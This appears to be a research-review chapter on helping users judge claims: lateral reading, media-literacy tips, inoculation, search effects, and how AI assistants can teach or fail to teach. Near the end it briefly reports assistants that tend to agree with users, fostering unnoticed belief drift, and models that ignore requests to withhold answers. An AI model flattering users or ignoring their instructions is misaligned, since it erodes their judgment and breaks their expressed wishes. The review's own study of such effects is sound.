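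None of this makes the answer objectionable. The counts contain information that "25 percent" left out, and if she now decides against screening, it is because of that information. The policy would be worse if the assistant used counts only when they made a risk look small, or if it withheld percentages from a nursing student who needed them for an exam. Bovens is right that we have to look at such details to judge a policy morally, and that calling it a boost or a nudge helps little.

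The assistant could also add a short lesson on how to turn any relative risk into counts, which is a boost by everyone's definition. The user can see what the lesson is for, and it won't affect her unless she reads it, accepts it and uses it. The only choice she loses is whether to receive it. Yet Grüne-Yanoff admits that people may find boosts meddlesome, and a woman who has just found a lump may not want a statistics lesson. The developer could avoid this by having the assistant offer the lesson in one line and wait for an answer. Without that offer, she might reasonably resent the lesson more than the counts, even though the lesson is more clearly a boost.

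## Lateral reading and media-literacy training

An assistant can also teach users to check sources. Knowing how to read a risk figure is little help if somebody made the figure up, and most people can't judge the research behind a medical claim they see online, but they can often find out who is making the claim. Lateral reading means judging an unfamiliar source by leaving it to see what other sources say about it. Researchers have tested this skill on schoolchildren, students and social media users, and have tested quicker kinds of training, such as lists of tips and short videos, on many thousands more. The results are harder to interpret than those for natural frequencies, because people can get better at rejecting false claims just by rejecting more claims overall, including true ones.

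### How fact-checkers read a website

The method comes from observing professional fact-checkers. Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, observed 10 historians with doctorates, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates as they evaluated live websites and looked up social and political issues. One task involved the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for American children's doctors, and the American College of Pediatricians, a much smaller group that broke away over adoption by same-sex couples. According to MiddleWeb's *Teach Students to Read Like Fact Checkers Do*, many of the historians judged the two websites by features such as fonts and footnotes, and some decided the College was more reputable. Footnotes are a fairly good sign in a scholarly journal, where editors and reviewers look at them, but anyone can add them to a website.

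The Stanford Daily's *Fact checkers best historians, Stanford students at judging source credibility* describes the historians and students as reading "vertically", which means staying on the page and studying it. The fact-checkers worked more like this:

1. Skim the page just long enough to see who published it.
2. Open new tabs and search for the publisher, not for more pages by the publisher.
3. Look down the list of results before clicking on any of them, which Wineburg and McGrew call "click restraint".
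4. Read what other sources say about who runs the organisation, who pays for it and what it wants.
5. Decide whether the original page is worth going back to.

Suppose the vaccine headline came from an organisation with a scientific-sounding name. Education Week (2023) gives a real example from nutrition, the International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI). If you search for the institute's name, you can find out that the confectionery company Mars left because it didn't want to be involved in "advocacy-led studies", and that Coca-Cola left in 2021. You won't learn either fact from ILSI's own website, however carefully you read it.

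Opening a new tab isn't enough. Some of the historians and students did leave the page, but Stanford News (2017) reports that they often searched badly, for example by leaving out the quotation marks that make a search engine look for an exact phrase. The comparison also can't show that lateral reading made the fact-checkers better, because they differed from the historians in many other ways, including years of practice at this task. To find out whether the method helps other people, researchers have to teach it to them.

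### From six lessons to an eleven-second pop-up

Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2021), in *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, did this in an urban school district. They trained high-school teachers, who taught six one-hour lessons over three months in a compulsory government course. Civil Beat's *Fact Checking 101* (2025), an account by one of the researchers, places the classes in Lincoln, Nebraska, and says that the students' performance nearly doubled. As with the vaccine headline, we would need to know the starting level to judge the size of the gain.

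The Stanford Graduate School of Education calls the study a randomized experiment, but the working paper describes a matched comparison, in which researchers compare similar classes instead of assigning them at random. If the classes that got the lessons had keener teachers, that could explain some of the difference. Still, six hours is not much class time, and the skill doesn't seem to need a classroom. *Lateral reading* (2021), a study with the same main title as Wineburg and McGrew's paper, found that college students could learn it in an online course taken in their own time. Other trials of lateral reading have had weaker results, and in some of them the untrained group had caught up within weeks.

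An assistant is unlikely to get six hours of a user's attention, but Panizza, Ronzani and colleagues (2022) tested a much shorter intervention in *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science*. In two experiments, 5,387 British adults each saw a single Facebook-style post about climate, COVID-19 or health and rated how scientifically valid it was. They could leave the page to look things up. Some first saw a pop-up that recommended lateral reading and click restraint, and typically spent 11 seconds on it. Others could double their 70 pence fee by judging the post correctly.

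In the first experiment the pop-up made people more likely to use the techniques but no more accurate overall. One reason may be that people rarely check a source they already trust. Among those who saw the pop-up, 20 percent used both techniques when they didn't know the source, but only 6.7 percent did when the source was a trusted one. The second experiment therefore used only posts from obscure sources:

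| Group | Judged the post correctly |
| --- | --- |
| No pop-up, no bonus | 64.6% |
| Pop-up | 66.2% |
| Bonus | 71.2% |
| Pop-up and bonus | 72.9% |

The pop-up had no statistically significant effect on correct judgments. It slightly improved a finer measure that gives more credit for confident correct answers, though this result became borderline when the analysis allowed for differences between posts. A 70-pence bonus helped more than the advice did, which suggests that many people could already check a claim reasonably well but didn't think it was worth the effort. Someone deciding about her own vaccination has a stronger reason to get the answer right, so she might make more use of the advice than these participants did.

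Distrust of a source also led some people in the experiment to reject a valid claim. In the first round, two posts covered the same scientific article in similar words, one from BBC News and the other from the Daily Mail, which most participants distrusted. 90.7 percent of those who saw the BBC version recognised that the claim was valid, compared with 77.3 percent of those who saw the Daily Mail version. Lateral reading gives people better grounds for trusting or distrusting a source, but an unreliable source can still be right.

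### Two ways to believe fewer false things

The most widely distributed training is a list of tips for spotting false news that Facebook showed to users in 14 countries in 2017. The tips, such as being sceptical of headlines that make shocking claims, don't require readers to leave the page. *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news* (Guess and colleagues, 2020) tested versions of them in the United States and India. In the American sample, 24 percent of people who had seen the tips rated a false headline as accurate, compared with 32 percent of those who hadn't.

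Belief in false headlines can drop in two ways, so this result may not be a clear success. The invented figures below show the shares of true and false items that people believe with no training and after each of two courses.

| Training | True items believed | False items believed | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| Course A | 70% | 25% | 45 points |
| Course B | 55% | 25% | 30 points |

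Both courses cut belief in false items by 15 points, but only Course A improved discernment, which is how much more people believe true items than false ones. Course B changed people's response bias, their overall tendency to call things true or false, making them more skeptical of true and false items alike. A researcher who showed people only false items would think the courses equally good.

This matters because most of what people read is true. Suppose someone sees 90 true items and 10 false ones. Without training, she judges 69 of the 100 correctly, believing 63 of the true ones and rejecting 6 of the false ones. After Course A she gets about 71 right. After Course B she gets only 57, because she now rejects so many true items. A course can therefore make someone much less likely to believe false items and still make her beliefs less accurate overall.

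Even the gap is an imperfect measure. If the people who took Course B became so suspicious that they believed only 5 percent of false items, they would probably believe about 20 percent of true ones. The gap would shrink to 15 points, although they could tell true from false as well as before. (This assumes that how plausible items seem follows a bell curve, with the same spread for true and false items.) *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) therefore uses a measure from signal detection theory, which studies how people pick out a signal from noise. The measure equals the chance that a person rates a random true item higher than a random false one, counting ties as half. Guessing would produce a score of 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. Making someone equally suspicious of everything doesn't change this score, since it depends only on which item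 she finds more believable.

*Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* adds a third possibility, "myside bias", the tendency to readily accept claims that suit one's own side and hold other claims to a higher standard.

By these standards Facebook's tips did fairly well. They lowered belief in false headlines more than belief in mainstream ones, which fell only from about 57 to 55 percent, so the gap between the two widened from about 25 points to 31. (The paper describes the 57 and 55 percent as the shares who rated mainstream headlines inaccurate, but its other results only make sense if these are the shares who rated them accurate.) The improvement was no smaller for headlines that suited people's politics. About three weeks later, the effect on belief in false headlines had shrunk by more than half but was still measurable, and belief in mainstream headlines was no longer noticeably affected.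 Guess and colleagues found no measurable change in which news sites people visited.

In India, a highly educated online sample improved by about 17 percent in relative terms, but the improvement had disappeared by the second survey. The tips had no detectable effect in a largely rural area of northern India, where interviewers met people face to face and few of them used social media.

### When training makes people doubt everything

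Other interventions look more like Course B. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) showed posts containing fact-checks, media-literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation to 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. They tested an existing version of each intervention and one they had designed to do less harm. All participants then rated several true and false claims.

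In both the United States and Poland, four of the six interventions made people significantly more doubtful of true claims. None had a significant effect in Hong Kong. In Poland, only the two kinds of fact-check reduced belief in false claims, so the summary is too generous in saying that all the interventions did. Only fact-checks in the United States clearly improved discernment. News coverage that stressed the threat of misinformation made discernment worse in Poland.

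Facebook's tips were among the exceptions, since they didn't significantly increase doubt about true claims in the United States or Poland. The redesigned tips, which taught people to look for bias instead of fake news, increased doubt about true claims in both countries and didn't reduce belief in false claims in the United States. Gentler wording may therefore not solve the problem. Hoes and colleagues also found that the original tips didn't significantly improve discernment, which seems to conflict with Guess and colleagues' result. But they split about 2,000 Americans into seven groups of fewer than 300, so they could easily have missed an effect the size of the one Guess and colleagues found. In the American follow-up a week later, all the effects had disappeared, including the harmful ones.

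Warnings about false news can also make people doubt true news, and *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults improves resilience* explains one way this could happen. In conversation, people usually assume that others are telling the truth, which makes them good at recognising true statements and poor at catching lies. When experimenters made participants suspicious of the people sending the messages, participants caught more lies but recognised fewer true statements.

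People already lean towards suspicion when they judge news. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 303 results from 67 articles, covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries. Participants were good at telling true news from false (the average difference in ratings was 1.12 standard deviations), but they made larger errors about true news than about false news. They were more sceptical of news that went against their politics, but they could tell true from false about equally well whether or not the news suited them. Pfänder and Altay conclude that researchers have more to gain by getting people to accept true news than by getting them to reject false news. However, professional fact-checkers had already debunked the false items, which may make them easier to spot than the average false claim. Many studies also showed the news as social media posts,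 which people trust less.

Misplaced doubt could do the most harm in health, and *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism* reports that tips made American adults more sceptical of both accurate and inaccurate cancer news. But health training doesn't have to do this. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a 2026 review, describes a trial of 250 American parents, some of whom listened to a short, story-based podcast about judging health claims. Compared with the control group, the listeners thought more critically about health claims and tended to prefer treatments with better evidence. Suspicion alone would not easily explain these results.

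A Hungarian trial, *Softly empowering a prosocial expert in the family*, seems to have produced a change like Course A's. Four weeks later, participants rated false political news as less accurate than the control group did, and rated true political news the same. The evidence that discernment improved is mixed. The standard test was significant, but in the trial's own Bayesian analysis the data were about four times as probable if discernment hadn't changed.

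### Inoculation, and how fast it fades

Inoculation, named by analogy with vaccination, means warning people that someone may try to mislead them, then showing them a weakened example of the trick and explaining how it works so that they will recognise it later. In 2022 Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues reported that short inoculation videos, shown as advertisements to more than five million YouTube users in the United States, improved people's ability to spot manipulative headlines for at least a day. Later campaigns in Germany received over 42 million views.

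*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 people that tested how quickly such effects fade. The experiments compared a text about the scientific consensus on climate change, a game called Bad News in which players spread misinformation, and a video about emotionally manipulative language. Some participants had a "booster" after about nine days, such as a repeat of the original text or a new version of the game. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

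| Format | Straight afterwards | 29 days later | 29 days later, with a booster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The formats aren't directly comparable, since each had its own test. The text had the easiest one, because it prepared people for a misleading petition about the same subject. (The paper is also inconsistent about the video. Its discussion says that the effect lost significance within two weeks, but its summary and the figures for the largest video experiment say it lasted a month.)

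How long the effect lasted depended mainly on how well people remembered what they had learned. The most effective video booster reviewed the technique. A reminder of the dangers of misinformation did not make people more motivated to resist it and did little for their memory. This suggests that an assistant would help users more with a one-minute refresher a week later than with a stronger warning at the start.

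The videos teach people to spot manipulation, and the test asked them to distinguish manipulative posts from neutral ones. This isn't quite the same as telling true from false, since a true report of a famine may use highly emotional language and a false claim about a vaccine can be calm. People also recognise a trick more easily when a researcher has just asked about it. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) accept that there is substantial evidence that inoculation improves this kind of recognition, but they found that it had only limited effects when people were browsing a feed.

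The evidence for the game Bad News is weaker still. More than a million people have played it, and early evaluations reported that players rated false headlines as less reliable afterwards. Two members of Seabrooke's team re-analysed the available data with a measure that separates discrimination from response bias. In nearly all the experiments, players had become more suspicious of news in general but no better at telling true from false, as in Course B.

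There were two exceptions. In one, the true headlines were so well known that people rated them almost as high as the scale allowed before playing, which left little room for the game to affect those ratings. In the other, a study of 1,002 people in India, discrimination improved by 0.45 standard deviations. But everyone saw the same two sets of headlines in the same order, one before the game and one after, so the second set may just have been easier. When Seabrooke and colleagues used the same headlines with 150 Indian participants and swapped the order of the sets for about half of them, neither discrimination nor response bias changed significantly.

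In a later experiment, players who also did exercises with feedback became very slightly better at telling true from false (by 0.06 standard deviations), and their shift towards suspicion was less than half as large as that of people who only played the game. Adding feedback may help because it can show players when they have wrongly rejected a true headline, which a game about spreading lies doesn't do.

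Averages from the wider literature don't settle the matter. In *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*, Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2025) raise serious doubts about a meta-analysis that an American Psychological Association consensus statement had cited. They know of no other meta-analysis that tries to cover all inoculation against misinformation.

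### When searching makes people more gullible

Lateral reading depends on search engines, and searching can backfire. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) asked thousands of Americans to judge popular news articles, mostly within two or three days of publication. Six professional fact-checkers judged the same articles. In some experiments, one group searched online before answering and another didn't. In others, each participant answered, searched, and answered again.

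In all five experiments, searching made people more likely to believe false or misleading articles. In the second, 17.6 percent of those who had correctly rejected a false article called it true after searching, while only 5.8 percent of those who had wrongly believed one changed their answer to false. The effect was about as large for articles at least three months old, by which time fact-checks might have appeared.

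Searching also increased belief in true articles, though not always significantly. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Experiment | False articles rated true | True articles rated true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Separate groups | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2. Same people before and after | +7.1 | +2.1 |
| 3. As 2, but months later | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. As 2, on COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 |
| 5. Separate groups, with browser tracking | +10.7 | +15.0 |

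Searching therefore partly had the opposite effect to Course B, because it made people more willing to believe things in general. In the first and fifth experiments, belief in true articles rose more than belief in false ones, so discernment, if anything, improved slightly. In the other three, discernment got worse. Belief in true articles rose mainly for those from low-quality outlets, perhaps because readers already tended to believe true stories in the mainstream press. How much harm searching does overall depends on what people look up. If they mostly search when a story seems dubious, they will look up false stories more often than assumed here.

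Aslett and colleagues attribute their finding to "data voids", topics or phrases about which a search engine finds little except unreliable pages. Low-quality outlets copy one another's stories and use distinctive phrases that reputable outlets don't. Someone who searches for such a phrase finds several sites that seem to confirm the story. In the fifth experiment, participants installed a browser extension that recorded their search results. Those whose results included a substantial share of unreliable sites were more likely to believe false articles than people who hadn't searched. Those who saw only very reliable sites were about as likely to believe them as people who hadn't searched.

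The best illustration is an article that claimed the United States faced an "engineered famine". Of the searches that included "engineered famine", 63 percent returned unreliable sites, compared with none of those that used "famine" without "engineered". The phrase works much like the loaded question about why so many doctors distrust a vaccine, except that it affects which evidence the person finds.

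Searching for an article's whole headline or web address is particularly risky. Of the searches that did this with a false article, 77 percent returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21 percent of other searches. But only about 9 percent of searches did this. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that around three quarters of the searches that returned unreliable sites used other search terms, so telling users not to paste headlines would help but wouldn't be enough.

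These experiments are evidence against simply telling people to "look it up", as many public campaigns do. They are much weaker evidence against lateral reading, because participants had only limited guidance, and Aslett and colleagues say that courses such as Wineburg's teach much more. A lateral reader would search for the outlet that published the famine story, not for the phrase "engineered famine", and would check who was behind the results before treating them as confirmation. That should keep the reader out of many data voids. It may not always work, because searching for an obscure outlet's name can also lead mainly to sites sympathetic to it. Aslett and colleagues say only that lateral reading deserves further testing.

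Searching doesn't always backfire, even without training. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos and then searched for information. Their average rating of the content's credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9 on a five-point scale. They already doubted the videos before searching, and reliable information about COVID-19 was easy to find, so searching may work less well for a new rumour.

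### Checking an answer that has no author

AI-written summaries have changed what people find when they search. Suppose the user leaves the page with the alarming vaccine headline, searches for the institute that published it, and finds an AI-written summary at the top of the results. If she reads there that a rival drug company funds the institute, she has her answer in seconds. But click restraint depends on seeing a list of sources and choosing among them, and the search engine has already selected the sources for the summary. She can't tell from the summary alone whether it relies on a newspaper investigation or on the institute's own "About us" page. To read laterally, she now has to open the sources behind the summary and find out who wrote them.

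Data voids could become harder to notice too. Ten links to outlets she has never heard of look odd, but an assistant's paragraph based on the same outlets may look like any other. A good system might instead tell her that "engineered famine" appears mainly on unreliable sites. Which happens depends on how the developer built the system, and she can't judge that from a single answer.

Lateral reading runs into a more basic difficulty when a user wants to check an assistant's answer. The first step is to find out who published the claim, but no person wrote it. The user could look up the developer to learn how accurate its models usually are and how it makes money. This is worth doing once, but it won't help her tell right answers from wrong ones, because both come from the same developer.

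If the answer cites sources, she can treat each one as an unfamiliar website, checking that it exists and contains what the assistant attributed to it, and then looking up its publisher. If the answer cites nothing, she can ask for sources or search for the claim itself. Searching for the claim is closer to what Aslett's participants did than to what the fact-checkers did, so the wording matters. "Heart inflammation after vaccination rate" is a better search than the assistant's sentence or a frightening phrase from a video.

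Asking a second assistant is quicker, but agreement between the two may be weak evidence that they are right. If both learned from much the same text or looked at the same web pages, they can share a mistake, as news outlets do when they copy one another's stories. Asking the first assistant whether it is sure is not lateral reading, because the user hasn't left the source.

People may not do much of this checking. In Panizza's experiment, hardly anyone investigated a source they trusted, and someone who uses an assistant every day probably trusts it. A developer could respond with general warnings that AI makes mistakes, but these risk having the same effect as Course B. If an assistant is right 95 times in 100, a user who believes everything it tells her is also right 95 times. If a warning makes her reject a fifth of its answers roughly at random, she is right only 77 times.

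Lateral reading can avoid this if a user saves it for answers where a mistake would do serious harm and a good source could settle the matter. She might take the assistant's word for how long a sore arm lasts after a vaccine, but read the vaccine trial before deciding that a past severe reaction is no reason to avoid a second dose. The assistant could tell her which of its claims most need checking. It could even teach her how to check them, although she would then be learning whom to trust from the source she is trying to judge.

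## Boosts delivered by an AI assistant

An assistant that teaches a user to check medical claims will usually also check them for her if she asks. This undermines the lesson, because she can have the assistant do any exercise for her. Some students seem to use chatbots this way. AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a Stanford University review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues, describes a study of an online maths platform used in American schools and colleges. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on text-based practice problems, which are easier to paste into a chatbot, than on graph-based ones. In supervised tests, they then did worse on text problems relative to graph problems.

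People who score well while using the assistant may have learned nothing. To find out whether the assistant has built a competence, researchers have to test how well people judge items they haven't seen before without its help.

### Dialogues that correct a belief

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on AI and false beliefs, which wasn't designed to teach a skill. People explained why they believed a conspiracy theory, and an AI chatbot respectfully countered those reasons. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reports that belief fell by 22 percent and the reduction lasted. In a follow-up to the 2024 experiment, the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people without counterevidence, and the effect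 disappeared.

The follow-up suggests that the evidence explains these dialogues' effect, so they aren't nudges on Piedrahita and Vermaire's view. They aren't boosts either, because they aim at one belief. Someone who has learned why a theory about the moon landings is wrong may be no better at judging a claim about a vaccine. The chatbot simply gives people an argument, as a well-informed and patient friend might. This avoids the complaint about bypassing reason, but a person could receive such arguments every day without learning to find one for herself.

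### A month with a persuasive chatbot

Rani and colleagues tested whether people pick up a skill from these conversations anyway. Sixty-seven adults in the United States and Britain completed three sessions over four weeks. In each session they went through the same steps:

1. Judge four news items, each a headline with an image, as real or fake. Two were real and two were AI-generated.
2. Discuss the same four items with a chatbot for up to nine rounds, then judge them again. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o with web search, and its instructions were adapted from those of Costello's team.
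3. Judge new items alone.

| Judgments compared | Change in accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Same items, after the discussion instead of before it | +21.3 points |
| Unaided, at the start of the session, in week 4 instead of week 0 | -6.8 points (not statistically significant) |
| Unaided, at the end of the session, in week 4 instead of week 0 | -15.3 points |

The 21-point gain mostly shows that the chatbot was right and that people believed it. The researchers had removed the six items their system misclassified, and participants who started out wrong changed their minds in 81 percent of conversations. None of the gain carried over to new items.

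The evidence that the chatbot made people worse at judging news is weaker than the evidence that they learned nothing useful from it. The study had no group that did the same tasks without AI, so some of the decline could reflect boredom by the third session. The decline was also almost entirely on fake items, while accuracy on real ones held steady. People who had become more trusting would have got better at recognising real news, and people who had stopped trying would probably have got worse at both. The researchers seem to have divided their 49 items among the three sessions, and harder fakes in the last one would produce this pattern.

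Participants also judged their own progress poorly. Eighteen of the 67 were sceptical of the chatbot at the start of the month but believed by the end that it had taught them something, although the group as a whole had not improved. Another participant realised that the chatbot had done the checking and admitted to being "fairly passive in this process".

Rani and colleagues suspect that a chatbot that asks questions would teach more than one that argues. In their data, guiding questions correlated with higher accuracy on new fake items after the discussion (0.29). But they correlated more strongly with accuracy before the discussion (0.46), so the chatbot may just have asked more questions when people were already doing well. The team also looked at 21 conversational strategies, enough for a few to correlate with accuracy by chance.

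### A Socratic chatbot in three countries

In *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) tested questioning directly in a larger trial, with about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore. "Metalearning" is their term for learning the checking procedure itself, not just the right answer about one claim. The false items were genuine photographs with misleading captions. One showed a 2020 pro-Trump parade in Amish Ohio, with a caption claiming that over 200,000 Amish voters had registered to vote for Trump in Pennsylvania in 2024.

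A control group got no correction. Other participants got links, a written explanation, or a chatbot that took them through five steps, asking a question at each one:

1. Does the image fit the caption?
2. Does the caption fit the evidence?
3. Where does the claim come from?
4. What does the surrounding evidence suggest?
5. What do these findings add up to?

The chatbot gave its verdict only after that. This design is close to what a developer would build to teach people to check claims. Immediately afterwards, the chatbot group showed the largest gain in discernment, but it was only 0.097 standard deviations, which would put the average person in that group ahead of about 54 percent of the control group. All three corrections also made people a little less willing to share false claims.

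A week later, when participants had no help, none of the groups had kept an advantage in discernment. Relative to the control group, discernment had fallen most in the chatbot group and least in the links group. Some of that fall is the early lead disappearing. But in India, the chatbot group's discernment fell by a similar amount on claims the chatbot had never discussed, which is hard to explain if they had learned the procedure.

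Jaidka and colleagues think conversation leads people to trust the verdict instead of rehearsing the steps. They cite another experiment in which 894 people in the United States and India got political information either from a chatbot or as a static list. The chatbot users felt more confident and thought they had learned more, but scored lower on discernment.

Another possible explanation is that participants hardly practised. They exchanged 12,912 messages across 3,823 conversations, or about 3.4 per conversation, which is too few to answer a question at each of five steps. Participants counted as having used the chatbot after a single exchange. By comparison, the school course in lateral reading took six hours. The trial is good evidence that one brief Socratic conversation doesn't build a lasting skill, but it isn't evidence about the effect of a month of such conversations.

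### Study modes and classroom trials

In 2025, OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT, Anthropic added a learning mode to Claude, and Google added Guided Learning to Gemini. A student who turns one on gets questions, hints and short exercises instead of a finished answer, and can switch back at any time. These modes are the closest thing to a boost in the main commercial assistants, although they were designed for coursework, not for judging news or health claims.

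There is little evidence on the modes themselves. The Stanford review lists a trial of Guided Learning, by Google's LearnLM team and an organisation called Fab AI, among the studies that found immediate learning gains. For eight weeks, teachers used Guided Learning in half of their maths lessons. Students worked in pairs towards objectives set by the teacher, with prepared prompts and class discussions. The trial compared this with standard teaching. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the software, and a student working alone at home would have neither the teacher nor the partner.

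Of the 1,686 papers on AI in education that the review had collected by June 2026, 52 met its standard for showing cause and effect. Most of the recent ones involved college students or other adults, and many were preprints. AI seemed to help more when students used it to understand material than when they used it to produce work, but neither use helped consistently. Among the recent studies of AI as a learning aid, the review cites nine papers that found immediate gains and four that found no benefit over ordinary materials or practice platforms.

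Press reports differed in emphasis. In *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, Schwartz (2026) reported for Education Week that some uses looked more promising than others but almost all came with caveats. In *AI-generated lesson plans save teachers time. Just don't let the kids know*, Meltzer (2026) wrote for Chalkbeat that most AI tools don't help students learn, a slightly stronger claim than the review's mixed results support. Pooled averages aren't a safe alternative, because an audit described in Barshay's (2026) *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* found serious flaws in research syntheses on AI in education, all of which had reached favourable conclusions.

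Some individual trials show people keeping what they learned with an AI assistant, at least in school subjects and over short periods. Contractor and Reyes had 211 American undergraduates study an unfamiliar technical topic with either AI or traditional resources. Those with AI knew more immediately afterwards and a week later, when they no longer had it. The gains lasted better among students who had mainly asked for explanations than among those who had mainly asked for drafts, but the students chose how to use the AI, so the difference may partly reflect the students themselves. In Taiwan, 770 high-school students took a five-month programming course with the same AI tutor. Those whose exercises adapted to their behaviour scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on an unaided exam than those who got a fixed sequence. Walker and colleagues say the research still doesn't show whether AI produces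 long-term gains.

In the previous edition of the review, published in March, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) leaned towards the view that a good teaching assistant withholds the answer, judging tools with teaching guardrails more promising than general chatbots. One of the studies behind this view, by Bastani and colleagues, found that Turkish high-school students who had practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse on a later exam than those who had used a tutor that gave hints.

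A newer experiment by Cao and colleagues suggests the opposite. They gave 199 American college students feedback from GPT-5 on practice tasks. Some students got the correct answer and an explanation at once, while others first got encouragement, prompts and hints. Those who got the answer at once did better on the test afterwards. The November review suggests that the quality of the hints may explain the difference. Teachers had supplied the guidance for the Turkish tutor, whereas in Cao's experiment the AI generated the hints and eventually revealed the answer. Another difference is that Cao's students had already tried the task when they saw the answer, so they could learn why their own attempt was wrong instead of just pasting in a question and copying the reply.

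### Whether models teach when users ask them to

An assistant can build a user's competence only if it doesn't do all the work for them. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) measured this in *HumanAgencyBench*, which tests how far AI models support people's ability to shape their own lives. In one of its six parts, Encourage Learning, a language model plays a student who asks a question and requests guidance without a direct answer. In one test, the student has noticed that adjusted R-squared, a measure of how well a statistical model fits, keeps falling as she adds variables, and she wants help working out why.

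Another model, OpenAI's o3, marks the reply. It starts at 10 points and loses some for each fault, down to a minimum of zero:

| Fault in the reply | Points lost |
| --- | --- |
| Gives the final answer or a complete solution | 7 |
| Gives a method that requires no active thinking from the student | 5 |
| Asks no guiding questions | 4 |
| Leaves out necessary background | 4 |
| Gives no direction for further learning | 2 |
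| Is confusing or pitched at the wrong level | 2 |

A reply that asked what the measure was for and suggested adding some random variables to see what happened scored 10, while a reply that explained everything scored zero.

Across 25 models and 500 such questions, the average score was 33.5 percent. Claude Opus 4.1 did best with 62.0 percent, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 with 57.5 percent. OpenAI's best model was GPT-5, with 42.9 percent. A typical reply went through the solution step by step and stated the answer at the end. Developers have since replaced these models, so these 2025 scores are not a guide to current assistants.

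The low average is striking because the students had explicitly asked not to be told the answer. The test therefore partly measures whether a model follows an instruction that goes against its tendency to give answers. It doesn't measure whether a model would offer to teach someone who had only asked for an answer, which is harder for a developer who wants to boost users. Each test is also a single exchange, while most teaching takes several.

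A high score also doesn't show that anyone learned anything. The immediate feedback that worked best in Cao's experiment would lose at least 7 of its 10 points on this benchmark, though Cao's students hadn't asked for hints. The marking is somewhat uncertain too, since o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed less about Encourage Learning than about any other part of the benchmark. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to treat the scores as targets, and suggest randomized trials in education to test how the behaviour affects people.

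A model that teaches well may also be bad at respecting users' aims. Anthropic's models did best on Encourage Learning but worst on a part of the benchmark that tests whether a model respects unusual values. There, the user has a value such as a strong preference for palindromes, and the model should help her act on it instead of steering her towards something more conventional, like money.

### Four points at which users can check themselves

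Even if people will nearly always have an assistant with them, they still need to know when to rely on it. Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026) propose boosts for this competence in *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*. Metacognition means keeping track of one's own thinking and deciding what to do about it, for instance by noticing that one feels sure and choosing to check anyway.

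Over many conversations, a user's beliefs shape what she asks, the assistant remembers her preferences and tends to agree with her, and she leaves more of the work to it as its answers come to suit her. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues call this mutual adjustment *entanglement*. It can lead to *drift*, a gradual and often unnoticed change in what she believes or how she acts. She might begin by using the assistant to explore arguments about vaccines and end up posting its claims without checking them. Drift can be harmless or even useful, as when someone slowly learns a subject. Drift can also happen when every answer is accurate, because fluent and agreeable answers may raise her confidence faster than her knowledge.

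The proposal identifies four points where a user could step in and gives simple rules for each. The table lists one rule per point, slightly reworded.

| Intervention point | When it applies | If-then rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Role gating | Before the conversation | If the decision has real-world consequences, then consult an independent source. |
| Confidence calibration | During the conversation | If an answer feels unusually smooth and I feel very sure, then ask for the strongest counterargument. |
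| Drift detection | Over days or weeks | If I keep rephrasing the same question, then pause or ask for other ways of seeing it. |
| Verification gating | Before acting | If I am about to act on the answer and the stakes are high, then make an independent check and wait before deciding. |

Role gating also involves deciding what role the assistant should play, such as tool, adviser or brainstorming partner. Someone who had a bad reaction to her first vaccine dose might use the assistant to list questions for her doctor, but not to decide whether to get the second. Users can write some of these rules into the assistant's settings as self-nudges.

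This framework has not yet been tested. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues say future research should measure whether people's confidence comes to match their accuracy, how often they verify answers, and whether the habits last through repeated use.

The rules are short enough to remember and don't require any knowledge of statistics, but those triggered by a feeling, such as feeling sure, only work if people notice the feeling. Modern assistants are fluent nearly all the time, so an "unusually smooth" answer may be hard to recognise. Drift is even harder to notice because it is gradual, although the weekly review that the proposal also suggests might help. Rules tied to an event, such as being about to book an appointment or share a post, seem more promising because the user can't easily miss the event.

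There is also some evidence against advising people to ask for a counterargument. In Rani's study, having the chatbot play devil's advocate was correlated with lower accuracy on fake items at the time (-0.56), and questions about people's confidence were correlated with lower accuracy afterwards (-0.42). Both analyses were exploratory, and the devil's advocate result rests on only six cases. Still, someone who is right and asks for the strongest case against her view may talk herself out of it. The rules about checking an independent source, by contrast, amount to a simple form of lateral reading.

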